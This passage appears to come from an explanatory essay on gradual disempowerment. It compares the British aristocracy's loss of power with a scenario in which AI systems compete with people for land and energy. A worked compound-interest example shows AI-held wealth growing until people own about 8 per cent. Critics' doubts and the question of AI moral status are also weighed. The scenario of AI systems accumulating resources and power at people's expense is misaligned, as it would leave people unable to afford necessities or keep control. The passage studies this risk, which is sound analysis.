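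The British aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed the same food, courts and hospitals. An economy that AI ran for other purposes might not need any of these. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could compete with people for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grew.

Suppose people own 90 per cent of all wealth and AI systems control the other 10 per cent. People earn a return of 5 per cent a year, AI systems earn 10 per cent, and both reinvest everything. After about 47 years each has half. After a century people are more than 130 times as rich as they were, but they own only 8 per cent of all wealth. If the price of land rises in line with total wealth, they can afford 130 times as many factory goods at today's prices, but only about an eleventh as much land as they could at the start.

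This depends on AI systems controlling their own wealth, which critics of gradual disempowerment doubt. It also assumes that people could not hire AI to manage their investments just as well. If they could, their share would not shrink in this way, but they would depend on AI for the decisions that kept them rich.

Most people approve of the aristocracy's loss of power because so many others gained from it. If AI systems can have experiences and interests, their gains from human disempowerment might also count morally. But nobody knows whether they can, and if they cannot, handing them power would benefit only the people who still received something in return.
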